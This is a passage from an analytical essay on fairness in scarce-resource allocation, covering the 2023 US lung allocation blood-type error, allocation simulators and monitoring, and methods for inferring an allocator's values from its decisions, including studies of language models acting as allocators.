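Leximin shortened the average wait by about six days and the longer waits by about 20, without reducing the number of matches. Shuffling did practically as well. When the simulation also allowed three-way cycles, the mean wait fell from 2.94 months to 2.80 under both methods.

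Most of the improvement came from removing an accidental priority in the software, and removing it requires no new weights. But the waiting times cover only pairs that found a match, about a quarter of those that arrived, so they don't show whether leximin helped the other three-quarters.

Leximin had a larger effect in a single run. Some pairs that the software almost never selected had about a one-in-five chance of selection under leximin. Over many months, pairs that miss out get further chances anyway, which may be why waiting times improved only modestly.

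### Weights as long-run entitlements

Nash welfare is the product of what everyone gets. In the four-pair example, maximising the product of the pairs' chances means choosing the three-way cycle two-thirds of the time, a compromise between leximin and the largest total.

Nash welfare also gives weights a clear long-run meaning. Suppose two hospitals share 90 scanner slots, and one values each slot at 10 while the other values each at 1. Maximising the sum of the hospitals' total values gives every slot to the first hospital, but maximising their product, which is Nash welfare, gives each hospital 45. If the first hospital claimed a slot was worth 1,000, it would still get 45, because multiplying all its values by the same number doesn't change which split is best. To give the first hospital twice the entitlement of the second, the planner squares its term in the product, and it gets 60 slots.

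*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reach such outcomes without a planner who knows everyone's needs. Its main example is a motorway with a few priority lanes. Each day, drivers bid for access with tokens called karma, which they can't buy or sell. The highest bidders get in and give up tokens, which the system then shares among the users. Someone who yields on an ordinary day therefore has more tokens for a day when they are late for a flight.

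Elokda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, self-interested bidding by all users maximizes the product of their long-run benefits. A planner could presumably increase a group's entitlement by giving it more tokens.

Karma depends on people needing the resource repeatedly. A patient hoping for one kidney has no later chance to use the karma they saved. The method is much better suited to hospitals that share scanners or researchers who share computers than to people on an organ waiting list.

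### Like cases in different weeks

Weights that change over time treat like cases differently. This is the main objection to them, and it also applies to voting rules that depend on past decisions. In the grants example, applications 3 and 5 both scored 5, but only the later one succeeded. The earlier one failed because it came after two strong candidates.

One reply is that fixed weights don't give people equal chances either. With A's weight fixed at 5.5, an A member has a 78% chance of getting a unit when the supply is 117 and a 65% chance when it is 90. In any system that hands out scarce things over time, some people arrive at an unlucky time.

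This reply is only partly convincing. Under a fixed points table, a patient who loses a kidney can at least learn that someone with more points got it. With a deficit counter, the reason may be that other members of the patient's group received more than their share of kidneys last month, which has nothing to do with that patient's own claim. The counter also makes up a group's earlier shortfall by favoring its current members, but the people who were passed over may have died or left by then.

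A better reply is to recalculate the weights only on announced dates and publish them each time. The same weights then apply to everyone whose case comes up between two dates. However, the outcome drifts from its target between reviews. If the supply rose from 117 to 140 just after a review, A's advantage would move from the intended 2 towards 1.6 until the next review. Such errors may partly cancel out for patients who wait for years.

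Infrequent updates also make the system harder to manipulate. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, simulated participants who learned by trial and error how to report their needs. When shadow prices changed after every decision, participants misreported to move later prices in their favour. Freezing prices for set periods, together with payments and occasional random allocations, made their reports nearly truthful. An organ programme can't charge patients, so it could use only part of this approach.

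Freund and colleagues point out that existing placement algorithms already subtract a price for each town. They argue that this price is the hard part to explain, and that a multiplier for each group adds little to the difficulty. The argument is reasonable, but it compares one opaque system with another. A kidney programme with a printed points table would lose more transparency by adding such weights.

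Continuous adjustment is easiest to justify where the same users return often and no single decision matters much, as with computing time. For organs, a published table that the programme recalculates once or twice a year seems better, even though it will meet the target less exactly.

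## Testing the rule in simulation and after launch

A programme can test a points table by simulating several years of decisions before adopting it and by counting who receives what afterwards. The United States did both when it changed its rules for allocating donor lungs in 2023. The simulation was wrong about patients with type O blood, and nobody noticed until the first counts came in, four months after the rules took effect.

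### A five-point weight worth half a point

A composite allocation score took effect for lungs on March 9, 2023. The previous rules had generally offered lungs to patients with the donor's blood type before those with another compatible type. The new score dropped that preference and gave extra points to patients with few compatible donors. Out of 100 points, 25 depended on urgency, 25 on expected survival after the transplant, and 5 on blood type.

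Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, explains how the score converted blood type into points. If a patient's blood type rules out a fraction x of donors, the calculation amounts to

points = 5 × (100ˣ − 1) / 99

Type O patients cannot use lungs from about half of donors, so they received 0.455 of the 5 possible points for blood type. Only a patient incompatible with every donor could get all 5. The same curve applied to antibodies, which can rule out nearly all donors, but blood type never rules out more than half, so every patient got less than half a point for it.

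The committee in charge had considered giving blood type more weight. But a 2021 simulation predicted that type O patients would get more transplants under every version of the score, so the committee feared that extra points would disadvantage everyone else.

The simulation had a basic fault, which was that it let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. The predicted gain for type O patients came from transplants that surgeons would never perform. The live system did screen out incompatible donors, as HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* confirms. (HRSA is the federal agency that oversees organ allocation.)

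| | Three months before the score | First three months of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants to type O patients | 308 | 276 |
| Type O patients' share of all transplants | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| Share of type O lungs that went to type O patients | 86.3% | 67.5% |
| Patients of all types who died or became too sick | 52 | 30 |

Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list in both periods. They were as urgent as other patients when they joined, but more urgent by the time they received lungs, which suggests that they were deteriorating while they waited. Yet the overall figures looked good, with lung transplants rising by 15.9%, according to HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*.

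Two simple checks could have exposed the fault before launch. One is to tabulate simulated transplants by donor and recipient blood type, where the count for every incompatible combination should be zero. The other is to re-rank real lists of candidates for past donors under the new score. Those lists already exclude incompatible patients. The national transplant registry, which had run the faulty simulation, used the second method to test the correction.

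Simulating the old rules might not have revealed the problem. Those rules favoured identical blood types, so most simulated transplants would have been compatible even without a screen.

### The correction and its effects

The new points took effect on September 27, 2023, after a two-week public consultation. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) lists both versions.

| Blood type | Donors ruled out | Old points | New points |
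|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.4550 | 5.0000 |
| B | 38% | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 14% | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The committee rescaled x so that type O patients would receive the full 5 points, and made the curve less steep. A type O patient's advantage over a type A patient rose from 0.41 points to 4.70, although blood type's official weight was still 5 out of 100. A straight-line scale would have given type B patients 3.8 points and type A patients 1.4. The committee rejected it because it would have increased the median distance between donor and recipient hospitals to an estimated 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the scale it chose.

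Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared periods of about six and a half months before and after the correction. After adjusting for urgency, height and other differences, they found that type O patients' transplant rate rose by 29%. It was still the lowest of any blood type. Monthly transplants to type O patients had already risen from 85 in the first full month of the score to 114 in the last month before the correction, so the new points probably don't account for the whole 29%.

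The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the new points had applied from the start, with the same total number of lung transplants. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants, and type A and B patients almost that many fewer. Deaths would have fallen by 4.6 among type O patients and risen by 4.8 among type A and B patients, so the total would have stayed about the same.

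The correction also had a side effect on height. Tall patients get lungs faster than short ones, and the correction narrowed this gap. A patient 175 cm tall had 1.65 times the transplant rate of one 160 cm tall before the correction, and 1.42 times afterwards. The committee had not changed the points for height, but when a score adds up many attributes, changing one can affect how much the others matter.

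The number of transplants alone makes the correction look better than it was. The next table uses figures from Weiss and Weibel (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution*, for three 90-day periods, the middle one being the last 90 days before the correction.

| | Before the score | Score with old points | Score with new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants to type O patients | 306 | 320 | 357 |
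| Type O share of everyone who waited | 50.3% | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| Type O transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting | 255 | 216 | 243 |
| Type A transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting | 329 | 422 | 452 |

Type O patients received 17% more transplants in the last period than in the first, but their transplant rate was slightly lower because more of them were waiting. Type A patients' rate was 1.3 times type O patients' rate before the score, 2.0 times under the old points and 1.9 times under the new ones. These rates are uncertain by 10% or more, but they give little sign that the correction restored the earlier balance.

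### The dispute over harm and disclosure

The Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024) made the error widely known. OPTN had reported roughly 35 fewer transplants to type O patients in the first three months. A team at the University of Colorado estimated the loss at 138.

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. OPTN's six-month report shows 601 transplants to type O patients, down from 646 in the previous six months, a loss of 45. But total lung transplants rose by 11.2%. If type O patients had shared equally in that growth, they would have received about 718, so by this measure they lost 117. The estimate of 58 by Lyden and colleagues compares the old points with the new ones rather than with equal growth.

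OPTN told the newspaper that nobody could accurately predict how many patients would have received a transplant or died under another policy. Researchers can't accurately predict what would have happened to each patient, but they can estimate a range for the group. Lyden and colleagues estimate 35 to 81 extra transplants.

The leaders of the American Society of Transplant Surgeons also objected to how OPTN had disclosed the error. They complained that it was "hidden in plain sight", mentioned in the middle of the six-month report instead of at the beginning. OPTN replied that its monitoring had worked as intended and that it had informed the people concerned. It refused to release its analysis of the cause, arguing that confidentiality encourages staff to be candid.

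Both sides are partly right about the monitoring, which did find an error that the simulation had missed. But other programmes also design their rules with simulators, and confidentiality makes it harder for them to check their own software because they don't know how a blood-type screen came to be missing.

### How allocation simulators work

An allocation simulator is a program that processes a long series of dated events. Patients join the waiting list, become sicker or leave, and donors arrive. Whenever a donor arrives, the program ranks the eligible patients under the rule being tested and simulates offers until someone accepts.

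Most of the events can come directly from historical records. But as in the heart simulations, no record shows what would have happened to a patient whose organ the simulated rule gives to someone else. *The ETKidney simulator* (de Ferrante, Laguna Goya and colleagues, 2025) simulates kidney allocation in Eurotransplant's eight member countries. For each such patient, it finds similar patients who were still waiting at the time of the real transplant, picks one at random and copies that person's later history.

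The simulator must also predict whether hospitals will accept each offer. The Eurotransplant program uses two statistical models estimated from past decisions. One predicts whether a hospital would accept the kidney for any of its patients, and the other predicts whether the hospital would accept it for the patient named in the offer.

Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026) built a similar program for lung allocation in the United States, described in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. It uses records of 10,279 patients and 8,289 donors from 2017 to 2019, under the rules that preceded the composite score. They adjusted six settings, such as how many times a lung can be offered before it becomes unusable, until the results matched the real averages for waiting times, offers per transplant, unused lungs and patients still waiting.

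Eurotransplant's kidney committee has used its simulator to look for a weight that would produce a chosen outcome. Patients with many antibodies were waiting longer than others. The committee wanted a patient's chance of a transplant not to fall as antibodies ruled out more donors, up to 85% of them. The researchers simulated several curves for awarding extra points, and one with a maximum of 133 points came closest to this aim.

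Another proposal tested in the simulator gave more weight to the tissue markers that matter most for a kidney's survival. This improved the match on those markers but reduced transplants by 5% to 12% for some already disadvantaged patients who have two identical copies of a marker.

### How closely simulations match the record

Researchers usually validate a simulator by running it many times on a past period, under the rules of the time, and comparing the average results with what happened.

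| Simulator and period | Outcome | Simulated | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurotransplant kidneys, April 2021 to January 2024 | Transplants | 7,546 | 7,549 |
| | Deaths on the waiting list | 1,146 | 1,140 |
| | Transplants in the main programme to patients whose antibodies rule out over 95% of donors | 101 | 121 |
| US lungs, 2017 to 2019 | Transplants | 7,345 | 7,352 |
| | Deaths on the waiting list | 507 | 516 |
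| | Transplants to type O patients | 3,239 | 3,308 |
| US lungs, 2016 | Transplants | 2,149 | 2,222 |
| | Removals without a transplant | 768 | 543 |

The nearly perfect totals are weak evidence that the programs are accurate, because the way each was set up almost guarantees them. De Ferrante and colleagues included only donors whose kidneys had gone to patients, and their program forces a patient to accept if everyone refuses. Shin and colleagues tuned their program to match the number of unused lungs. Since every recovered lung is either used or unused, that also nearly fixes the number of transplants.

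Results for particular groups are harder to reproduce. The Eurotransplant simulator gave the most sensitised patients 17% fewer kidneys than they actually received. The researchers suspect that a new laboratory procedure, introduced in January 2023, made hospitals more willing to accept kidneys for these patients than their earlier decisions implied.

The lung simulator reproduced the distribution of blood types well but predicted only 2,204 transplants for patients aged 65 to 74, compared with 2,439 in reality. Shin and colleagues report a statistical test in which the simulated and actual age distributions hardly differ (p = 0.95), but that result appears only if the test treats percentages as patient counts. With the actual counts, the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

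The 2016 comparison is the closest to what a policy maker needs, because different geographic rules applied that year. The simulator, still set up for the later rules, overestimated removals without a transplant by 41%. Shin and colleagues regard this gap as expected and describe the exercise as a robustness check. But a committee uses a simulator to predict results under rules that have never applied, so such errors matter more to it than a close fit to the tuning period. de Ferrante and colleagues could not run such a test because Eurotransplant's rules have changed little since the 1990s.

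### When patients respond to the rules

A simulation with no programming errors can still be misleading if people behave differently under the new rule. The model used to design the 2014 reform of US kidney allocation assumed that they would not, and used past decisions to predict whether a patient would accept a given kidney, whatever rule was being tested. But as Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues explain in *Dynamic Incentives in Waitlist Mechanisms*, a patient who expects a better offer soon has less reason to accept the current one, and that expectation depends on the rule.

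In one example, a kidney arrives each month, and its value to any patient is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each month of waiting subtracts 1/6 from the value a patient eventually gets, and a kidney goes to waste if two patients refuse it. Under first come, first served, the patient at the front of the queue gets an offer every month and accepts only a kidney worth at least 0.42. The second patient accepts anything above 0.18, so 18% of kidneys go to waste.

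Now suppose a lottery reorders the first three patients each month. Each patient comes first only one month in three, so a patient who waits to be first again loses 3 × 1/6 = 0.5 on average. That equals the value of the average kidney, so patients accept any kidney they are offered and none are wasted. A simulator that assumed patients refuse the same kidneys as before the lottery would wrongly predict that they still turn down the worst ones.

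Data on 17 million kidney offers fit this account. Highly sensitised patients, who can expect fewer offers, accept a larger share of those they get. The difference persists after adjusting for patient and donor characteristics, although sensitised patients may also differ in ways the data do not record.

In *Equilibrium Allocations under Alternative Waitlist Designs* (2019), Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues estimated how much these responses matter. They inferred how much different patients value different kidneys from decisions by patients in the New York area, then calculated what patients would accept under other rules. The table shows the predicted change in discarded kidneys relative to the pre-2014 rules, with and without these responses.

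| Rule | Change in discards if patients don't respond | Change in discards if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 reform | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| First come, first served | +0.1% | +2.1% |
| Last come, first served | −2.7% | −24.8% |

Under last come, first served, patients become much less selective because those who refuse a kidney move down the list as others join. Discards fall by a quarter, but patients receive kidneys that suit them badly. On average, the rule harms patients as much as losing half of all donors would.

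Ignoring responses made almost no difference to the predicted discards for the 2014 reform, which mostly moved kidneys from older patients to younger and more sensitised ones. It mattered more for the alternatives the committee could have considered. Agarwal and colleagues designed a priority system that would benefit patients as much as an 18.2% increase in donors, but would leave nearly a third of patient types clearly worse off. A version that protected almost all patient types would still match the benefit of a 12.2% increase. Ranking patients by how much they would value the kidney would match an increase of less than 4%.

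To calculate these figures, the researchers assumed that patients correctly judge their future chances. They also could not compare the new designs with real results, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Waits that rise and fall

Average waiting times can also hide how people respond to the rules. *Dynamic Matching in Overloaded Waiting Lists* (Leshno, 2022) studies a waiting list for two kinds of item, such as apartments in two districts. Half of the items are of each kind, and half of the people prefer each kind, so supply and demand balance. Someone offered the kind they don't prefer can take it or keep their place and wait for the other.

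Suppose there are two kinds of item, and people will wait up to six months for the kind they prefer. One item arrives each month, so each kind arrives every two months on average. If three people are already waiting for one kind, the next person who wants it would wait eight months on average, so they take the other kind instead. Queues this long form by chance, and Leshno's formula implies that one item in eight goes to someone who wanted the other kind, even though everyone could get the kind they prefer in the long run.

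A partial remedy is to give each new item to a random member of the group waiting for that kind. People who join when the group is large then face a shorter wait than they would at the back of a queue, so more of them are willing to wait. In this example, the mismatch falls from 12.5% to 10%. The model leaves out deaths and urgency, so it fits housing better than organs. It still shows why a simulator needs to model the wait each person faces when deciding, not just the average wait.

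### When doctors respond

Doctors can also change the information that goes into a score. In the first three months of the lung score, the number of patients whose doctors had asked for an exception rose from 38 to 120, according to HRSA. A rule that let each patient have several exceptions may explain part of the increase. Lyden and colleagues note that type O patients received a disproportionate share of exceptions, so their disadvantage under the published points may have been larger than it appears from the transplant figures.

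Heart allocation has a similar problem. The six urgency tiers introduced in 2018 depend partly on treatment, such as whether a patient has a temporary pump. Listings in the high-urgency tiers rose afterwards. Some of these patients may have been sicker than earlier ones, but a doctor can also move a patient up by choosing a treatment that qualifies. If many doctors do this, the top tier becomes crowded and each patient in it has less of an advantage. A simulator that replays old medical records won't reflect these changes in treatment.

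### Refused offers and organs that bypass the list

Refusals limit what any ranking can achieve. Patients accepted fewer than 0.2% of the kidney offers that Agarwal and colleagues examined, mainly because the least desirable kidneys were refused thousands of times. Patients accepted 18.1% of the first ten offers for each kidney.

If transplant centres refused no heart offers, the estimated gain would be 23%. Persuading centres to accept more offers could achieve at most this much, because some refusals are right, such as when a surgeon sees that a heart is too small. The earlier life-years comparisons assumed no refusals, so they are optimistic.

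After many refusals, the people placing an organ may stop following the list to avoid losing it. Eurotransplant arranged 11% of its kidney-only transplants from 2014 to 2023 this way. In one procedure, nearby hospitals have an hour to propose patients, and the highest-ranked of them gets the kidney. In another, the first hospital to respond gets the kidney, so priority points have no effect.

In the United States this practice is called allocation out of sequence. de Ferrante and colleagues note that the US kidney simulator does not include it. Their own simulator does, but it predicted 623 such transplants in the programme for older donors' kidneys, when there were only 508. This appears to be why it also gave 28% too many of these kidneys to patients under 65.

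A group's realized priority can fall when more organs bypass the list, even if nobody changes the weights. Suppose a group receives 60% of the organs that follow the list but only 30% of those that bypass it. The group gets 57% of all organs if one in ten bypasses the list, and 51% if three in ten do. Monitoring should therefore count the two kinds of transplant separately.

### What to monitor

The plan Swanner describes for lungs is a good starting point. For each blood type, it tracks how many people wait, how long they wait, how many die or become too sick for a transplant, and how many receive one. It also records how urgent recipients are, how far the lungs travel, how well recipients do afterwards, and which donors' lungs go to which patients.

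Some of these measures reveal a problem much sooner than others. The fall in type O transplants from 308 to 276 could easily have been chance, since two such periods would differ by at least that much about one time in five if nothing had changed. But chance would produce a fall in their share from 45.8% to 35.4% less than once in 10,000. The share of type O lungs going to type O patients was an even clearer signal.

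A monthly check could have caught the problem earlier. According to Weiss and Weibel's counts, type O patients received 46% of transplants in the two months before the launch period and 33% in the first full month after it. By late April, about eleven weeks before the committee saw the first report, that gap was already too large to dismiss as chance.

Deaths are the most important outcome, but differences in death rates take the longest to detect. Only 38 patients of all blood types died or became too sick for a transplant in the 90 days after the correction, and just one of them had type AB blood. The margin of error for type AB patients' death rate was 1 to 255 per 100 patient-years. For a group this small, a programme has to combine several years of data.

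### Why the first months mislead

The first months after a rule change are useful for finding mistakes, but they are a poor measure of lasting effects because the people waiting on the first day accumulated under the old rule. If the new rule favours them, many receive organs quickly, and the rate then falls as the backlog clears.

In this invented example, 60 hard-to-match patients join a transplant list each year. Patients leave the list without a transplant at a rate of 15% a year. Under the old rule, the transplant rate is 5% a year, so the pool settles at 300 patients. A reform raises that rate to 60%.

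| Time | Patients waiting | Transplants, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 300 | 15 |
| Just after it | 300 | 180 |
| One year later | 184 | 110 |
| Three years later | 103 | 62 |
| Long run | 80 | 48 |

The reform eventually triples the number of transplants, but in the first month the increase is twelvefold. Similarly, after the 2014 kidney reform gave very highly sensitised patients much more priority, their transplants surged and then declined as the patients who had been waiting longest left the list.

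The lung figures also fit this pattern. Type A patients received 83 and 92 transplants in the two months before the launch period. In the first three full months of the new score they received 128, 112 and 134, and then between 93 and 97 a month until the correction. Under the old rules, many type A patients had waited behind type O patients for type O lungs. When the new score took effect, the most urgent of them could move ahead, and once they had left the list, only newly listed patients could do so. Weiss and Weibel don't discuss this explanation, and changes in the supply of donors may have contributed.

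The correction's apparent success therefore depends on the comparison period. Type O patients received 357 transplants in the 90 days after the correction, which is 29% more than in the score's first three months but only 12% more than in the last three months before the correction.

The same caution applies when comparing a simulation with early results. Agarwal and colleagues calculate only the steady state, not the transition to it, so a reform's first-year figures could neither confirm nor refute their predictions.

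How long a programme should wait before judging a new rule depends on how long patients stay in the pool. By Little's law, type O lung patients spent an average of roughly four months on the active list before the score took effect, so a year covers about three average stays. OPTN planned lung reports after three and six months and then annually for three years, which should be long enough for the backlog to clear. Many kidney patients are still waiting after three years, so if a kidney programme stopped monitoring then, its final results might still reflect its old rules.

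## Judging an allocator's values from its record

Anyone can read OPTN's points table, but a private lender may keep its weights secret, and a language model that allocates resources has no table to publish. Without a published table, a regulator or patient group has to infer the allocator's values from who received what.

Totals are a poor guide to an allocator's values. In the two-group lottery with 117 units a year, an auditor who saw that 67% of A and 50% of B got a unit would infer a weight of 1.33 for A, although the actual weight was 2. With 26 units a year, the auditor would infer 1.83.

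An auditor could recover the weight of 2 from the ratio of the groups' odds, but only if the auditor knew that the system was a lottery and that both groups left the pool at the same rate. If A members left twice as fast as B members, the same shares would imply a weight of 4. If the system instead always chose the person with the highest weight, 96% of A and 21% of B would get a unit. The odds ratio would then give a weight of about 90, even though any weight above 1 would have produced the same shares.

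An auditor can learn even less from totals about a rule that only breaks ties. In the kidney exchange that Freedman and colleagues simulated, match rates were almost identical whether the highest-ranked patients had 361 times the weight of the lowest-ranked or only 1.007 times. An auditor could work out the patients' ranking from these rates, but not how far apart their weights were.

### What a record of each decision adds

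A decision-level record lists everyone who was eligible for each unit and who got it. In the lottery with 117 units, about 33 A members and 50 B members are waiting at any time. A members win 67 units a year and B members win 50, which is two wins a year for each waiting A member and one for each waiting B member. The ratio of these rates is 2, the true weight, and the auditor can calculate it without knowing how many people leave or why.

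Chance still limits how precisely the auditor can estimate the weight. After one year and 117 draws, the auditor could say only that it was probably between 1.4 and 2.9.

A list of recipients isn't enough for this calculation. It would show that A members got 57% of the units, but not whether the lottery favoured them or they made up 57% of the pool.

### Recovering the weights behind lung offers

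The US rules for allocating lungs in 2018 make a good test of such methods because the rules were public. They sorted candidates into 36 classes by distance from the donor, age and blood type. Within each class, they ranked older children and adults by a lung allocation score from 0 to 100, which depended mostly on urgency and partly on expected survival after a transplant.

Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, tried to summarise these rules as a single weighted sum. They used 6,466 ranked lists for adult donors, with an average of 402 candidates each, or 2.6 million entries in all. Their rank-ordered choice model treats each list as a series of contests. The first candidate beats everyone else on the list, the second beats everyone below, and so on. In each contest, a candidate's chance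 of winning is

e^(own score) / sum of e^(score) over everyone still in the contest

This is the weighted lottery again, with e^(score) as the weight. The table shows what the model recovered.

| Difference between two candidates | Change in score | Equivalent change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 more points on the lung allocation score | +1.0 | 143 nautical miles closer |
| Same blood type as the donor, not just a compatible one | +2.0 | 288 nautical miles closer |
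| Under 12 years old | −1.6 | 229 nautical miles further away |

The model fit well on average. In a sample of 2,359 lists, the mean rank correlation between the fitted and actual orders was 0.93 (Spearman's) or 0.80 (Kendall's). A Kendall correlation of 0.80 means that the model put about 90% of pairs of candidates in the right order.

But the rules never treated 25 points as equivalent to 143 miles. A candidate within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital always came before an otherwise similar adult outside that circle, and distance did not affect the order of candidates inside it. Suppose one adult is 200 miles away with a score of 50, and another with the same blood type is 251 miles away with a score of 90. The rules put the nearer candidate first, but the fitted model puts the sicker one first, by 2.85 to 1.61. Stewart and colleagues describe the distance weight as a blend of infinite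 importance between zones and none within them. The blend probably also depends on where the candidates are, so the same rules could produce a different weight in another year.

The candidate pool also affects the claim that distance mattered most. The researchers measured each attribute's importance by the largest difference it could make to the score, which was 30.9 for distance and 3.8 for the lung allocation score. But the figure for distance comes from comparing a candidate at the donor hospital with one 4,415 miles away. Among candidates within 250 miles, distance could change the fitted score by only 1.75.

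Even the sign of a weight can depend on which decisions are in the data. Being under 12 lowered a candidate's score by 1.6 when the donor was an adult but raised it by 1.9 when the donor was under 18. An auditor who had only the lists for adult donors would conclude that the system gave children lower priority.

The method needs data on the candidates who were passed over, because it compares the winner of each contest with the losers. Stewart and colleagues had the full ranked lists, but these left out candidates whom a filter had already removed, for instance because their hospital did not accept donors above a certain age. The weights therefore don't reflect any priorities built into those filters.

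The researchers warn that the recovered weights may not be the ones policymakers intended. They see the weights as useful mainly for comparison with those people think the policy should have. OPTN's lung committee made such a comparison while designing the composite score.

### Who is favoured and who benefits

A correct set of weights still doesn't explain why a group has priority. The allocator may value the group more, or may expect its members to gain more. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a way to separate the two. In simplified form, their model is

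priority = welfare weight × (value of the expected effects + value of receiving anything at all)

Suppose a programme gives two households equal priority, and the total in brackets is 300 for the first and 200 for the second. The second household's welfare weight must then be 1.5 times the first's.

They studied PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began paying cash to poor households in 1997 and ranked them by a poverty score. The government enrolled 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and made another 186 wait until 2000, which let the economists estimate how much different kinds of household gained. They then fitted the same kind of rank-ordered model to 7,767 households.

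Based on the ranking alone, indigenous households had about 1.8 times the priority of otherwise similar households. But they also gained more from the programme. Once the model accounted for this, their welfare weight was about 0.84 times that of other households. For a revised poverty score the government introduced in 2003, the estimated ratio was slightly above 1.

The finding that larger benefits explain much of the priority given to indigenous households is more secure than the finding that their welfare weight is below 1. When the economists measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, that weight rose above 1, but the preference for these households was still much weaker than the ranking suggested.

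The method also requires some characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not the welfare weight the policy gives it. Björkegren and colleagues used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Without such characteristics, welfare weights alone could explain any ranking, however much each household gained. An auditor who can't justify assuming that a characteristic has no effect on the weights can fix some of the values, for example by assuming that only health matters, and estimate the rest.

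Organ programmes can't randomly withhold transplants to measure their benefit, so an auditor would have to rely on predicted survival. The predictions in the heart studies were weak, and errors in them would make the allocator appear to have preferences it doesn't have.

### Values, foresight and beliefs

A policy that plans ahead can also look as if it favours one group. In the earlier example with potentials, the AB patient would gain a year more from the heart than the O patient, but the forward-looking policy scored the O patient 3.2 years higher because the AB patient was more likely to get a later heart. A myopic policy that gave O patients a bonus of 4.2 years would choose the O patient by the same margin.

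If a change in supply cuts the AB patient's chance of a later heart from 60% to 20%, the forward-looking policy chooses the AB patient, by 8 to 7.2, while the myopic policy still chooses the O patient. But a forward-looking policy with an outdated forecast of 60% would also choose the O patient. The auditor has to see the forecast to tell whether the choice reflects a preference or a mistaken forecast.

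Real policies raise the same problem. The 2023 lung score gave few points for type O blood because of a faulty simulation, but an outsider could have read this as indifference to patients with that blood type.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's goals from its actions, treats this problem formally. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that usually picks better options but sometimes picks worse ones. The observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action a in each situation s, written π(a|s), and how actions lead to new situations. The paper proves that the reward

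f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next situation)

explains this behaviour perfectly for any function v whatsoever. Here λ measures how random the agent's choices are, γ is how much the next step counts, and v(s) is the total value the agent expects from situation s onwards. Every possible view of the future therefore has its own set of values that fits the record.

The record contains too few numbers to determine the reward. With 1,000 situations and two options in each, the reward consists of 2,000 numbers. The record supplies only 1,000 independent numbers, because the chances of choosing the two options in each situation add up to 1.

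If the agent is known to be myopic, γ is zero and the last term disappears. Then v(s) adds the same amount to every option in a situation, so the record reveals how much more the agent values one option than another, relative to λ. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods in the field tacitly assume a myopic agent. The models fitted to lung offers and PROGRESA also assume this. The assumption is reasonable for a fixed ranking rule, but if these models were fitted to a system with potentials, the potentials would be misread as values.

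An agent that always takes its best option reveals even less, since its choices show how it ranks the options but not how much it prefers one to another. The tie-breaking weights of 361 and 1.007 were hard to tell apart for a similar reason.

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, from its behaviour under two different discount factors (values of γ) or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which two environments are enough. A change that doesn't affect anyone's future chances adds no information, so an auditor learns little about foresight in heart allocation from a year in which only the number of kidneys changed.

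Most of these results assume that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), earlier work on identifiability did not cover other patterns of discounting. A programme focused mainly on its next annual report might follow one of these other patterns.

### Language models as allocators

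Researchers have started to attribute values to language models based on how they allocate scarce resources, often in single decisions. The results depend on the role a model is given. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models such as GPT-4o prioritized efficiency when dividing goods among other people, unless the instructions asked for fairness.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the model the role of one of four people dividing ten items and asked for its view of its own share. Here the models applied stricter standards of fairness than 150 human participants who had seen the same cases. The wording of the question also affected the reasoning of the three models the researchers analysed. When these models could see everyone's share, they reasoned about fair shares or envy if asked whether their own was acceptable, but about their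 own gain if asked whether they wanted to swap.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, found that language models choosing between kidney patients rarely expressed indecision, even when they could flip a coin. This matters more when decisions repeat, because a model that very slightly prefers younger patients and never flips the coin could give them every one of 100 kidneys. Its record would then look the same as that of a model that gave older patients no weight.

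*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models as allocators. Each handed out tasks one at a time, over about 100 rounds, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The tasks stood for job opportunities, so recipients that got more of them counted as better off. Efficiency was the number of successes divided by the cost of the answers. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so an equal split would score 1. Splitting the tasks equally among six recipients and giving the other six nothing would score 0.5.

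| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the most efficient recipients so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi-K2-0711 (fairest model) | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

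Two simple rules achieved higher combined scores than any of the models, and random choice was fairer than every model. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are strongly utilitarian, meaning they favour total output over equality.

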